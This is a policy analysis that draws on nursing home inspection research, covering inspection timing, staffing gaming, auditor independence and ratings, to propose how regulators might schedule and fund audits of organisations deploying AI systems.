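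CMS's main evidence for the shorter inspection is a pilot that began in 2023 and covered more than 100 homes in 22 states. According to CMS, inspectors found non-compliance and risks to residents at rates comparable to full inspections. But serious problems should be rare in highly rated homes, so a pilot of this size could easily fail to detect a difference. Suppose full inspections would have found serious deficiencies in five of 100 homes and short ones in only three. The rates would look similar, even though the short inspections had missed two of the five homes with serious deficiencies. In a stronger test, one team would do a full inspection and another a short one at each of a large number of homes.

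Research on ratings gives each side some support. Chen and Dillender found that inspection ratings predict which homes are better than others, but are unlikely to show how good their care is in absolute terms. A regulator that has to cut inspections can reasonably use the ratings to decide where. The ratings are weaker evidence that a five-star home is safe enough for a lighter check, though families may take CMS's icon to mean that it is. LTCCC suggests that families should instead treat the icon as a warning that nobody has inspected the home vigorously.

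### Choosing which AI deployers to audit

A regulator with too few AI auditors would probably also want to send them where the risk is greatest, but it would first need to know who the deployers are. CMS has a complete list of the nursing homes that receive federal money. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, so regulators struggle to find audit targets. Their paper reviews audit systems in industries from finance to food safety, including nursing home inspections, and draws lessons for AI.

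The regulator would also need current information that deployers cannot easily alter. Past audit results go out of date when a deployer changes the system. A hospital could pass three audits, then switch models or raise its alert threshold the following week. A counterpart to CMS's rule on changes of ownership would remove a deployer's low-risk status after any major change to the model, its settings or the people it is used on. An update from a developer could affect hundreds of deployers at once, so the rule would have to distinguish minor updates from major ones.

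Complaints could help decide who gets inspected. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and they see benefits in a national system for reporting AI incidents. But some people are less likely to complain than others. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems such as damaged streets to their city's 311 system. Problems with AI decisions can also be harder to notice. A relative visiting a nursing home can see that a call bell has gone unanswered, but a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used software.

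An inspection system that responds quickly to complaints can still miss a problem when it receives none. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) describes a method that ranks restaurants for inspection using their past scores and online customer reviews. It caught seven restaurants, four of them on the day a customer posted a relevant review. But it missed The Counter, whose inspection score had dropped from 82 to 72. The restaurant closed 79 days later, too soon for its score and the time since its last inspection to move it up the list. The researchers had no customer reviews from that period and do not know whether nobody wrote any or their data collection missed them.

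A low-risk deployer could fail unnoticed in the same way, so the regulator should also fully audit some low-risk deployers at random. Suppose it classes 1,000 deployers as low risk and fully audits 50 of them. If 100 of the 1,000 have a serious problem that an audit would detect, the chance that all 50 pass is below 1%. If only 20 do, the chance is more than a third. Random audits of this size would reveal a badly wrong risk ranking but could miss a smaller error.

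Targeting inspections might work better for AI than for nursing homes if deployers kept reliable logs and tracked the results of their decisions. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient it classed as low risk got worse. An employer usually doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so its logs would be much less helpful.

### When accreditors offered to replace government inspectors

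Most AI audit laws let the audited company hire its auditor, and the US government once considered a similar arrangement for nursing homes.

Hospitals can use private accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's standards. In the 1990s Congress asked whether nursing homes should be able to do the same. The Health Care Financing Administration, now called CMS, responded in 1998 with a study comparing inspections by the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, with government inspections of the same homes. The Joint Commission often missed serious problems that government inspectors found. The agency advised against the change, and nursing homes still need a government inspection to take part in Medicare.

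This is a warning against relying on private audits, but it does not show that payment was the cause. The Joint Commission usually announced its visits in advance at the time, and it focused more on how a home was organised than state inspectors did. The federal agency also had an interest in the outcome, since it was judging a possible replacement for a system it ran.

### The Gujarat trial

Better evidence on payment comes from factories in India. The western state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year randomised trial covering 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

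For the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

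Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly when they were assigned at random than when the plant hired them. This suggests that the problem was the incentive, and that replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved it.

The trial tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. A law that adopted only one of them might achieve much less. Pollution is also easier to check than many aspects of AI use. A technician can hold a probe in a chimney, and an auditor can similarly rerun an AI system's stored decisions. But two honest auditors may reasonably disagree about whether nurses exercise independent judgement.

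### Evidence from other industries

The problem seen in Gujarat also occurs in car inspections. Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed their car. Owners who can choose favour lenient stations, and the stations compete by being lenient. A deployer that can change auditors every year could put similar pressure on an AI auditor to be lenient.

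Other paid work can create a similar conflict. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the standards. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. The energy company Enron, whose accounts proved false, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. But a study of experts who advise the targets of takeover bids found that opportunities to sell other services did not lower the quality of their independent reports.

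Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were easier on factories they had inspected before. Rotating auditors between clients is one remedy, but Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. In one study of financial audits, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new lead partner took over, which may mean a fresh reviewer noticed old mistakes. The study found few other benefits. An auditor who leaves also takes away knowledge of the client, and a new one might need months to learn how a large hospital's records fit together.

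Raji and colleagues also describe how AI companies can shape the audits they commission. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, a rival, controlled the scope of its audit and how the public heard about the results. It also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

In every audit system the paper reviews where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor must be accredited. But accreditation mainly shows that an auditor is competent, and an accredited auditor still has an interest in being hired again. The paper therefore argues that there are significant benefits to having a regulator or accreditor choose the auditor, or to paying auditors from a central fund.

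Raji and colleagues also argue for an oversight board, modelled on the one Congress set up for financial auditors after Enron. The proposed board could discipline auditors, require rotation and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditors whom the American board could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, who were mostly abroad. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the two groups worked in different countries, but it is consistent with Gujarat's use of repeat measurements.

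### Paying for AI audits without letting clients choose

A regulator can fund audits through fees on deployers without letting them choose their auditors. England's CQC gets most of its income from compulsory fees paid by care providers, who cannot take their money to a more lenient inspector. An AI regulator could charge each deployer a fee based on its size and risk, pool the money, and use it to pay auditors that the regulator assigns from an approved list. This would also make the budget less dependent on yearly decisions by legislators, which have left American nursing home inspections short of money. However, the CQC has a backlog despite its fees, so fees alone do not guarantee enough inspections.

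The regulator would need a separate list of auditors for each field and would choose at random from it, because a specialist in hospital systems might know little about lending. If a field had only two qualified auditors, both might soon know every client well, and random assignment would do little to keep them independent. Auditors with links to a deployer or its supplier would have to decline the audit, which could leave nobody available.

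The regulator would then repeat a random share of the audits. A second auditor could rerun a sample of decisions from the original logs and visit the deployer to see whether staff used the system as the first report described. The visit should come soon after the first audit, because the deployer might change its settings in the meantime and make an accurate report look false. The regulator would need to record who did each audit and where else that person had worked, so that it could tell whether some auditors consistently missed problems or whether an auditor was checking a colleague's work.

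## How predictable timing changes behaviour between inspections

Even when a regulator assigns, pays and double-checks an auditor, the audited organisation can still predict the visit. Nursing homes do not know the date of their next inspection, but they can estimate it roughly from the date of the last one. Gandhi and colleagues measured how homes respond.

The inspection hazard is the probability that a home is inspected in a given week, if it has not been inspected since its last inspection before that week. If 200 homes have reached week 45 without another inspection, and inspectors visit ten of them that week, the hazard in week 45 is 5%. The hazard is close to zero for about 35 weeks after an inspection, and then it climbs steeply. Time since the last inspection is also a good predictor of when the next one will happen for New York restaurants, American mines, public housing and drug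 manufacturers.

Nursing homes appear to respond to a general sense that a visit is due, rather than to tip-offs about the exact date. Staffing does not rise in the days before inspectors arrive, though it jumps once they are in the building. Inspectors also find more deficiencies when they come earlier in the cycle than usual, which would be odd if homes had advance notice.

### What homes do while they wait

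No single record shows how hard a home is trying, so the researchers built an effort index from nine measures. Six are staff hours per resident: total, registered nurse, administrator, full-time, overtime and weekend. The other three are whether the home used contract workers, the share of residents free of physical restraints, and the share not on antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to sedate people. The researchers combined the measures using factor analysis, which estimates the hidden quantity that best explains why they rise and fall together.

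The index mostly measures staffing. It tracks total staffing hours almost perfectly, antipsychotic use weakly, and restraint use hardly at all. It would not show that a nurse on shift had stopped turning bedbound residents to prevent sores.

Nursing homes' effort follows a U-shape between inspections. It starts high after an inspection and declines for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check corrections. It then stays flat through the middle of the cycle and climbs again as the next inspection becomes more likely. Staffing drops as soon as the last revisit ends. In states with shorter cycles, homes increase their effort faster, which is good evidence that they are reacting to inspection risk rather than to some other annual event. For-profit homes respond more than non-profit ones.

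Effort is measured in standard deviations of a home's own weekly effort during weeks 21 to 30, so one unit is an ordinary week-to-week fluctuation for that home. Effort rises by only about 0.15 units from the middle of the cycle to the end.

### Survival follows the same path

Residents' four-week survival, the main health outcome, is higher soon after an inspection, dips in the middle of the cycle and recovers as the next inspection approaches. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

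About 410 of every 10,000 residents (4.1%) die in any four-week period. An increase in effort of one standard deviation would be associated with about 22 fewer of these deaths, and the actual increase of 0.15 standard deviations with about three fewer. Such a small difference was detectable because the data included 351 million weekly observations of residents.

Most of the effect comes from people in the first 90 days of a stay, many of whom have just left hospital. Survival among long-stay residents barely changes over the cycle. The pattern persists over follow-ups of 8, 12, 26 or 52 weeks, so the extra effort does more than postpone deaths by a few days. Residents' ability to eat, use the toilet and get out of bed without help also dips mid-cycle.

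Survival could improve without better care if homes took in healthier people when they expected inspectors. To check, the researchers predicted each resident's survival from facts known at admission, such as age, chronic conditions and any recent hospital stay. Predicted survival stayed level through the inspection cycle, and the researchers could rule out changes of more than 0.02% among all residents and 0.14% among new admissions.

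Another check used only patients' home addresses and how recently inspectors had visited nearby nursing homes, regardless of which home each patient entered. Survival was again linked to the inspection cycle. A change in who enters nursing homes could still explain some of the result, but only if it did not show up in patients' age, diagnosis or hospital history.

The 5.4% figure reflects the combined effect of everything a home increases before an inspection. Besides the extra staff hours, managers may watch more closely and staff may follow care plans more strictly, so paying for the same hours in a month when no inspection is expected might achieve less.

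### The home's weekly choice

Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate how other inspection schedules would affect homes' behaviour. In the model, a home chooses its effort each week. The home knows how long ago inspectors last came, and therefore the hazard *h(w)* in week *w*, but not when they will return.

Inspectors judge the home on its effort stock, a running average in which recent weeks count most. With the estimated values, the stock *s* after a week of effort *e* is:

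*s(w) = 0.75 × e(w) + 0.25 × s(w − 1)*

This week's effort makes up three-quarters of the stock, and effort from three weeks ago makes up only about 1%. So a home that slacks for nine months and then works hard for a month will look almost the same to inspectors as one that worked hard all year.

Effort has two main costs. One rises with the square of effort, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The other rises with the square of the gap between this week's effort and the existing stock, because a home that suddenly increases staffing has to recruit, train and pay overtime. The researchers estimate that this adjustment cost rises much more steeply than the first, which explains why homes start preparing weeks or months ahead.

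Each week the home picks the effort that gives it the best expected result:

*V(w) = max over e of { −cost + h(w) × [inspection result + β × value of a new cycle] + (1 − h(w)) × β × V(w + 1) }*

*V(w)* is the value to the home of being in week *w* with its current stock, and β, set at 0.99, makes next week count slightly less than this week. If inspectors come, the home gets a result that depends on its stock, and a new cycle starts. Otherwise it carries its stock into the following week. In week 22 the hazard is tiny, so the effect of any extra effort the home pays for will have faded long before inspectors come. In week 50 an inspection could come at any time, so extra effort is worth the money.

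The model also accounts for what the regulator knows about a home's quality. Quality has a fixed part, which the regulator eventually learns, and a part that drifts from week to week. An inspection reveals nearly all of a home's quality at the time. But at the estimated rate of drift, the information about the changing part loses about 10% of its value each week, so half is gone after six or seven weeks.

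### Why steady risk gets more effort than concentrated risk

In the data, effort rises with the risk of inspection, but each increase in risk adds less effort than the last, a pattern economists call concave. As a small example shows, a steady risk therefore produces more total effort than a varying risk with the same average.

Suppose a home operates for two periods, and the regulator has the resources for a total inspection probability of 32% across them. Each extra hour of care saves the home $300 if inspectors come. The cost of extra hours rises quickly, because the home uses spare staff first, then overtime, then agency nurses. Let *x* extra hours cost *x*³ dollars.

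With a 32% risk, each extra hour is worth $96 to the home on average. The home adds hours until the next one costs $96, at about 5.7 hours. With a 16% risk, each extra hour is worth $48, and the home stops at 4 hours.

| | Risk in period 1 | Risk in period 2 | Extra hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0% | 32% | 0 and 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Steady | 16% | 16% | 4 and 4 | 4 |

With the same number of inspections, steady risk produces about 40% more care than concentrated risk. This is because doubling the risk less than doubles the extra hours. If it exactly doubled them, both schedules would produce the same average, and if it more than doubled them, concentrated risk would produce more care.

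### What the simulations found

Gandhi and colleagues then ran their model under different schedules. Under the "unpredictable" schedule, a home that has not yet been inspected has the same chance of inspection every week. Under the "fully predictable" schedule, every home knows it will be inspected in week 53.

| Schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
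|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fully predictable | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more inspections, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, unpredictable | 1,225 | 56.8% |
| 25% fewer inspections, current timing | 661 | 53.7% |
| 25% fewer inspections, unpredictable | 735 | 52.8% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year without adding any, about as many as inspecting 10% more often with the current timing. Making them fully predictable would save 115 fewer lives a year than the current timing does. Inspecting 25% more often would save 226 more, but state agencies already struggle to keep up. If a state cut inspections by a quarter, unpredictable timing would offset only about a third of the lives lost.

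More frequent inspections also do more good when homes cannot predict them. This advantage over current timing is 50% according to the paper's introduction, but about 9% when calculated from its results table (247 extra lives saved against 226).

Unpredictable timing would reduce the regulator's information from 56.3% to 54.8%. In both figures, 46.7 points represent the fixed part of a home's quality, which the researchers assume the regulator learns under any schedule. The remaining 9.6 points under current timing concern recent changes, so losing 1.5 points would remove about 16% of what the regulator knows about them. Families choosing a home might notice that loss. Even so, a regulator would have to value each point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing.

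### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the study, which the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) summarised in February, estimated that current inspections save 850.6 lives and that unpredictable timing would add about 12%. The later version estimates 88 to 96 extra lives saved, but that range reflects only uncertainty in the model's own parameters. The estimated link between effort and survival is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 14%.

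The assumption about the revisit period matters more. Gandhi and colleagues had little data on how inspectors schedule revisits, so they held homes' behaviour in those weeks fixed under every schedule. When they removed the revisit period altogether, their estimate of the lives saved by current inspections rose from 886 to 1,402, and their estimate of the additional lives saved by unpredictability rose from 92 to 143. The proportional gain from unpredictability stayed at about 10%.

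The model counts only the effort that homes make because they fear an inspection, and leaves out the benefit of correcting the problems inspectors find. The researchers reasonably call 886 conservative for this reason, but the omission may also make unpredictable timing look better than it is, because some homes would go for years without anyone making them correct anything. The model also treats every expected deficiency as equally bad for the home, though a home surely fears a finding of immediate jeopardy more than one about food labels.

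Nobody has yet observed a nursing home with the same chance of inspection every week. Homes in the data pass through weeks with a 2% chance, but they know it will soon rise, and some of their effort in those weeks is preparation. A home with a 2% chance every week indefinitely might respond less. The staffing data also come from 2017 to 2019, before pandemic backlogs made inspection dates more erratic.

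### The 15-month limit leaves little room for chance

Under a constant hazard, a home would have about a 1 in 53 chance of being inspected each week, no matter how recently it was last inspected. The probability of going 65 weeks without an inspection is (52/53)⁶⁵, so about 29% of homes would wait more than 15 months, the federal limit. About 14% would wait more than two years, and 5% more than three.

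Adding a deadline does not solve the problem. Suppose a state kept the weekly chance at 1 in 53 and inspected every remaining home in week 65. The average gap would fall to about 38 weeks, and the state would need about 41% more inspections. It could bring the average gap back to 53 weeks by cutting the weekly chance to 0.66%, but it would then inspect about 65% of homes in week 65, so most homes could predict the exact week.

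Inspection timing can be unpredictable only if the maximum gap between inspections is much longer than the average gap, and American law sets the maximum only 12 weeks above the average. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) gives an example of scheduling software that rejects any plan whose gaps fail a statistical test for constant risk of inspection, and that also limits the longest gap. A planner can satisfy both rules if the limit is several times the average gap.

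Congress could extend the limit, but some bad homes would then go two or three years without a full inspection. A safer option might be to keep the full inspection within 15 months and add short, random visits between inspections. With those visits, the change would no longer be free, and the study did not simulate this option.

### Nights and weekends

CMS has done more to vary the hour when inspectors arrive than the month. But states are required to start only one inspection in ten outside office hours. If a state does only that minimum, a home inspected once a year can expect an off-hours start about once a decade and a weekend start about once every 20 years.

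The guidance in CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026), which took effect on 30 April, also sets minimum times on site. According to PALTmed (2026), a standard inspection must continue on consecutive calendar days, including weekends and holidays. A four-day inspection that starts on a Thursday will therefore cover a weekend. However, the staff will have known about the inspectors since Thursday, so the team will not see an ordinary weekend.

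The revised guidance also covers complaint inspections. *Summary of SOM Chap 5 and 7 Updates* (2026), by the residents' advocacy group Consumer Voice, says inspectors must normally come on two consecutive days. They should plan to stay at least five hours after they arrive, unless they can finish sooner.

CMS said that the changes restated existing policy, according to LeadingAge, so they may make little difference in practice. They also keep the yearly inspection cycle. Staff at a home inspected on a Sunday night in March can still be fairly sure that the next standard inspection will not come before the autumn.

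### When a fixed date works better

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality changes over time. In the model, random inspections with the same chance of occurring at any time are best if the regulator mainly wants to make the firm work hard, but regular inspections are best if it mainly wants to know the firm's quality, because a random visit may come soon after the last one and add little information.

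A regulator that wants the benefits of both predictable and random timing should combine them. After an inspection, the firm gets a fixed period without inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and gives the rest a constant weekly chance of inspection. Nursing homes currently get the period without inspections, but their chance of inspection afterward is not constant.

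The kind of work also matters. Suppose a funder pays a researcher to make a discovery, and the grant ends when the discovery is made. A researcher who works hard may finish before a review is due, but one who idles will still be on the grant and will fail the review. A fixed review date therefore discourages idling, and the funder often doesn't have to pay for the review.

A guard at a power plant who stops checking the equipment may cause a breakdown that ends the job long before next year's review. The distant review therefore does little to deter a guard who has already decided to stop checking. A constant risk of inspection gives the guard a reason to keep checking every week.

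Inspectors may also miss recent neglect because it has not yet left evidence. A second visit soon after a clean one would then find little, which is a reason to space visits out. But if a firm can quickly make up for past neglect, surprise visits become valuable again. Nursing homes fit this last case because most of their work is maintenance and the effort stock lets a good month make up for several bad ones.

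### Timing audits of AI systems that change

If a regulator applied the Illinois law's yearly audit rule to deployers, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans might have its audit every March. If the bank installed a new version in April, that version would run for 11 months before an auditor saw it. This could happen even at an honest bank, because any sensible manager would avoid a major change just before an audit and might schedule it for just after.

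A random audit date would remove the safe period. If each week had a 1-in-52 chance of an audit, the April version would have about a 40% chance of being audited within six months, compared with none under the fixed schedule. Random dates are good at preventing gaming, but they also leave some long gaps, which makes them poor at keeping up with ordinary changes. A bank that updates its system at arbitrary times would wait an average of six months for a fixed annual audit and a full year for a random one.

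Audits triggered by updates handle change better than scheduled audits do. A nursing home's quality usually changes gradually, but an AI system may behave the same way for months and then change in an afternoon, which makes the last audit out of date. California's SB 1119 already uses such a trigger for chatbot updates that raise the risk to children.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss triggers for assessments inside companies developing the most advanced models. Their examples include a large gain in capability, access to new tools, weaker monitoring and a serious incident. They warn that evaluators would often depend on the company to report a trigger, and that some triggers, such as an incident, occur only after harm has been done.

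A deployer could also avoid a trigger by making many small changes. If a hospital must report any rise of more than ten points in its alert threshold, it can go from 30 to 60 in six steps of five without reporting any of them. The rule should therefore compare the current system with the version the auditor last examined, not with the one just before it. A random delay before the audit would also help, because if the audit could come at any time in the three months after an update, the hospital could not simply bring in extra reviewers for the launch.

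The nursing home model suggests that fixed audit dates could work even worse for software. Homes prepare gradually because hiring and training are slow and expensive, so residents get some benefit for weeks before an inspection. A hospital can reset an alert threshold in a minute, so if it knew the audit date, it could use a risky setting until the night before. This difference disappears where good performance depends on people, because trained reviewers take as long to find as nurses do.

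Surprise audits are harder to arrange. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may need time to vet auditors, prepare devices for them and arrange supervision. A regulator could settle most of this at the start of the year and keep only the date secret. They also argue that surprise adds little when the company could not easily manipulate what the auditor is checking. For example, an auditor can confirm on a fixed date that a deployer has built an appeals process, but it is better to check without warning whether staff read the appeals.

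### What logs can replace

If a deployer keeps good logs, the date of the audit matters much less. An auditor who arrives in March can pick a random week from the previous October and rerun its decisions. If the auditor picks five weeks out of 52 at random, every week has nearly a 10% chance of selection, including the week after the last audit, so the deployer faces constant risk even though it knows when the auditor will come.

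This works only if the deployer cannot alter the logs and keeps each old version of the model and its settings. If the supplier has withdrawn October's version, the auditor can read its decisions but cannot test how it would have treated other applicants.

Logs can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled the activity, so the system no longer covered it. An auditor should compare the logs with a separate count, such as the number of loan letters a bank sent.

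Even complete records may not change behaviour. CMS was already collecting daily payroll data in the years Gandhi and colleagues studied, yet staffing still rose and fell with the inspection cycle. This weakens the suggestion in the research on late inspections that homes keep staffing steady because CMS can see it. Perhaps homes cared more about inspectors' findings than about a staffing score. Logging might likewise fail to change a deployer's behaviour if nobody read the logs or if a bad week carried no penalty.

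Continuous review of logs would come closest to constant oversight. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a permanent presence at frontier developers, and note that each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. A resident evaluator would be excessive for a clinic with one AI tool, but software could check the clinic's logs every day and alert an auditor when error rates or settings changed. The auditor could then stop a fault within days, whereas one who samples old weeks may find it months after patients have come to harm.

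Timing still matters for anything the logs do not record, such as whether a nurse who closed an alert at 3 a.m. had looked at the patient. To find that out, someone has to be on the ward at night, on a date the hospital could not predict.

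## What changes while inspectors are present, and what ratings still show

Inspectors arrive unannounced but stay for about five days, long enough for a nursing home to call in staff and delay admitting new residents. Chen and Dillender measured how much homes change during a visit and whether the resulting ratings still separate better homes from worse ones.

### The days of the visit

The researchers used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 for more than 15,000 homes. They compared staffing in the 30 days on either side of an inspection's last day with staffing at the same home 31 to 100 days away. They also adjusted for each home's usual staffing for the year, the month and the day of the week, since homes have fewer nurses on Sundays anyway. The remaining difference should be the effect of the inspection, unless something else made those days unusual. That is unlikely, because inspections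 happen almost evenly through the year, and the results hold when the researchers leave out holidays or any single week.

Staffing peaks on the day before the inspection ends, when the largest share of homes have inspectors in the building all day.

| Daily measure | Usual level per home | Change on the peak day |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse hours | 127 | +10.2 (8%) |
| Nurse-assistant hours | 195 | +6.6 (3%) |
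| Hours of all staff | about 400 | +23.6 (6%) |
| Admissions | 0.79 | −9% |
| Temporary discharges | 0.23 | +4% |

The extra 23.6 hours equal about three eight-hour shifts. Existing employees work almost all of the extra nursing hours, so homes seem to add shifts rather than hire temporary nurses. Hours also rise for every other main staff group, including social workers and dietitians.

A temporary discharge is one where the resident returns to a nursing home within two weeks. In nearly all the extra ones, the resident went to hospital and came back to the same home. Sending residents away raises the number of staff per resident even if nobody works longer. Sicker residents were no more likely to go than others, which suggests that some of these hospital trips were unnecessary. The changes are small, though, with about one extra temporary discharge and seven fewer admissions across 100 homes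 on the peak day.

More residents also had flu and pneumonia vaccinations around the time of an inspection. Antipsychotic use seemed to fall slightly, and the use of physical restraints hardly changed.

Nearly all of these changes disappear the day after inspectors leave. Staff hours return to their usual level or fall slightly below it. Vaccination rates stay higher for longer, because they fall only as new residents replace vaccinated ones.

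This sudden drop is compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that effort stays above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, because the two studies use different baselines. Chen and Dillender's "usual level" comes from the months just before and after an inspection, when homes are already making a little more effort than in the middle of the cycle. Effort can therefore return to that level overnight and still be higher than in mid-cycle.

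Some of the extra work may be innocent. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call in staff to help inspectors tour the building and interview residents. A home busy with an inspection may also have less time to admit people. Either way, inspectors see more staff than the home normally has.

### Which homes respond most

For-profit homes and homes with poor past ratings add more staff hours than others, and may have the most to gain from a good result. The increase is also larger where many homes compete for residents and where more registered nurses live nearby. Temporary discharges rise most at homes affiliated with a hospital, which can probably transfer residents there more easily.

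These correlations do not prove why a home responds, but they are consistent with the idea that a home needs both a reason to look better during an inspection and the means to do it. A large hospital with spare clinicians could prepare its AI system for an audit in ways that a small clinic could not, so audit results might overstate everyday performance more at the hospital.

### Do homes know the date?

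The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that homes often know when inspectors are coming. In Chen and Dillender's data, staffing begins to rise about ten days before the recorded inspection date. But that date is the last day of the inspection, and CMS told the researchers that it had no reliable record of when inspections began, so the early rise doesn't by itself show that homes knew in advance.

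A home might call in extra nurses on Monday morning, when inspectors arrive for a visit that ends on Friday. If the data record only the Friday, the nurses seem to have come four days before the inspection.

Gandhi and colleagues used inspection start dates, obtained through a freedom of information request, to show that staffing jumps only once inspectors arrive and stays high for about four days. When they lined up the same records by end date, staffing falsely appeared to rise before inspectors arrived.

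This makes widespread tip-offs unlikely, but it does not rule out all advance preparation. Chen and Dillender point out that many health care employers set rotas in advance, so extra staff on the first day could reflect an earlier decision. They also found that vaccinations and temporary discharges peak earlier than staffing, which might mean homes begin both before inspectors arrive. But the data would look the same if a home vaccinated residents on the first day of the visit and added most staff on the fourth. Gandhi and colleagues' check by start date covered only staffing, so it cannot show whether vaccinations and discharges began before the visit.

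### Why ratings still carry information

If every nursing home looks better than usual during an inspection, ratings probably overstate the homes' usual quality, but they could still show which homes are better than others. This is difficult to test because people do not enter nursing homes at random. If healthier patients tend to choose highly rated homes, those homes will have fewer deaths even if their care is no better.

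Chen and Dillender dealt with this by using where patients lived. They split the nursing homes in each state into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, based on inspection scores. For each patient, they subtracted the distance to the nearest lower-rated home from the distance to the nearest higher-rated one.

Two equally ill patients in the same county might live at different distances from the same two nursing homes. If one lives two miles from the higher-rated home and six miles from the lower-rated one, and the other lives the reverse, the first is more likely to enter the higher-rated home because it is closer. Economists call relative distance an "instrument" here because it affects which home patients enter but should be unrelated to their health.

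The sample covered the first nursing home stay of 5.6 million Medicare patients between 2014 and 2019. For each extra unit of relative distance, the share of patients entering a higher-rated home fell by 1.635 percentage points, and the share who died within 90 days rose by 0.012 percentage points. If distance affects survival only by changing which home patients enter, those extra deaths must come from the 1.635% of patients who entered a lower-rated home because of distance. Dividing 0.012 by 0.01635 gives a mortality difference of about 0.73 percentage points for those patients.

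After adjusting for age, illness and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that 90-day mortality is 0.8 percentage points lower in higher-rated homes, a 5.2% reduction relative to the average of about 15%. The gap widens over the first 180 days and then persists for at least a year, so higher-rated homes do more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

The main threat to this result is that people who live near good homes may be healthier to begin with. But the death rate that the researchers predicted from patients' age and medical history did not vary with relative distance. Adding controls for local income, education and unemployment made little difference. The result also held when they left out patients whose stays overlapped with the two weeks before or after an inspection's last day, so the temporary improvement during visits does not explain it.

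Ratings are still a weak guide to any one home. They explain 10.3% of the variance in homes' effects on 90-day mortality, a correlation of about 0.32. If ratings and mortality effects both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen homes would have the better effect on survival about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Gaming also appears to make ratings less useful. Among the quarter of homes that added the most staff hours during inspections, the link between rating and mortality was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

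However, a 2024 study by Andrew Olenski and Szymon Sacher, cited by Chen and Dillender, found almost no correlation between a home's inspection stars and its effect on residents' survival. Chen and Dillender suggest this is because the stars also count complaint inspections, which vary in scope and depend on who complains. Their own measure uses only standard inspections. If they are right, complaints may be more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for scoring homes.

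### Ranking homes is easier than certifying them

Suppose five homes need a score of 70 to pass. Each improves during the inspection, and the weaker homes improve more.

| Home | Score on an ordinary day | Temporary gain | Score during inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| B | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| C | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| D | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| E | 82 | 1 | 83 |

The five homes rank in the same order in both columns of scores, so a family choosing between B and D would still be right to prefer D. But B, C, D and E all pass the inspection, and only D and E meet the standard on an ordinary day, so the inspection wrongly certifies B and C.

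Raising the pass mark to 75 would fix the problem here, but the regulator would need the ordinary scores to know that. The ranking can also be wrong. If A gained 20 points instead of 10, it would score 75 and overtake both B and C.

CMS uses inspections both to compare homes within a state, through its inspection stars, and to decide whether a home meets the fixed standards required for Medicare and Medicaid money. Chen and Dillender's results give some support to the stars but cast doubt on whether a home that passes inspection also meets the standards on ordinary days.

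Audits of AI deployers would often have to establish whether a deployer meets a fixed standard, which is harder than ranking deployers. For example, an auditor might need to check whether a person reviews every rejected application, or whether a hospital system misses fewer than 5% of deteriorating patients. A ranking could still be useful if the results were somewhat inflated, but auditors would have to examine many similar deployers in the same way, which California's SB 813 does not ensure.

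Stored decisions would make certification easier, because an auditor could compare a deployer's usual performance with the standard directly.

### Does it help to arrive unannounced?

American nursing home inspections are already unannounced, so the two economics papers have no data on scheduled visits, and Gandhi and colleagues could only simulate them. Studies elsewhere have directly compared scheduled and unannounced visits, with mixed results.

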